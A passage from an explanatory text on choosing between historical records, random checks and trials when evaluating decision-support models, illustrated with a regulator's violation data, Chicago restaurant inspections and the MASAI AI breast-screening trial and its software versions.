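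The regulator could not use this rule because it has one new model and no history of earlier ones. An agency that had tested a hundred updates to its model, each both on past records and in a live trial, might be able to.

### Choosing between records, checks and trials

An organisation can start with the cheapest evidence and go further only if that leaves the choice open.

1. **Use existing records** if they contain outcomes for every disputed case, or if the bounds on the improvement exclude zero under limits that the staff who made the decisions accept. The regulator's range, from 2 fewer violations a month to 38 more, fails this test. Its records could still support a narrower change, such as using the model to shorten a lenient officer's list.
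2. **Use random checks** if acting only reveals the outcome, checking is ethical, and the model will choose cases without anyone reinterpreting its scores. For a regulator that only counts violations, the six-month trial of disputed reports is simply a larger set of random checks. The smaller programme of 20 checks a month had little more than a 60% chance of a clear result in six months.
3. **Run a short trial** if staff will decide with the model's advice, or if acting changes the outcome. The outcome, or a substitute already checked against the late outcome, must arrive within weeks. The formula must also give a length the organisation can afford, and the trial must cover the period in which staff learn to use the advice.
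4. **Run a longer trial** if the outcome takes months or years to appear and has no proven substitute, if the advantage may vary over the year, or if the people whose cases are in the queue will adapt. The trial should last at least one full cycle of the caseload, plus the time the last outcomes take to appear. If the formula gives decades, as it did for deaths, no trial will settle that question. The organisation then has to judge on less severe outcomes and keep a random share of cases under the old system after it switches.

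Chicago's restaurant inspections mostly need only the first step, because the city visits every restaurant anyway, but the test should cover a full year. To tell whether a poor result reflects a bad restaurant or a strict inspector, the city could assign inspectors at random for a while. To learn whether earlier visits prevent food poisoning, it would need a longer trial that compared districts.

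In breast screening, past X-rays can show how well software ranks known cancers, but not how radiologists will respond to it. Random checks would mean invasive tests on healthy women. A fairly short trial can count the cancers found, and in the MASAI trial the AI-supported arm found more of them with 44% less reading work. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which take longer to appear. These are cancers that come to light between screening rounds, including those that screening missed. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, and the AI-supported arm had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

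By then, a newer version of the software existed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the MASAI trial used the software's risk score to decide whether one radiologist or two would read each scan. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that installs the newer version will therefore send somewhat different scans to a second radiologist than the trial did. It can compare the two versions on stored scans within weeks, but it will have to count interval cancers for years to learn whether the trial's result still holds.
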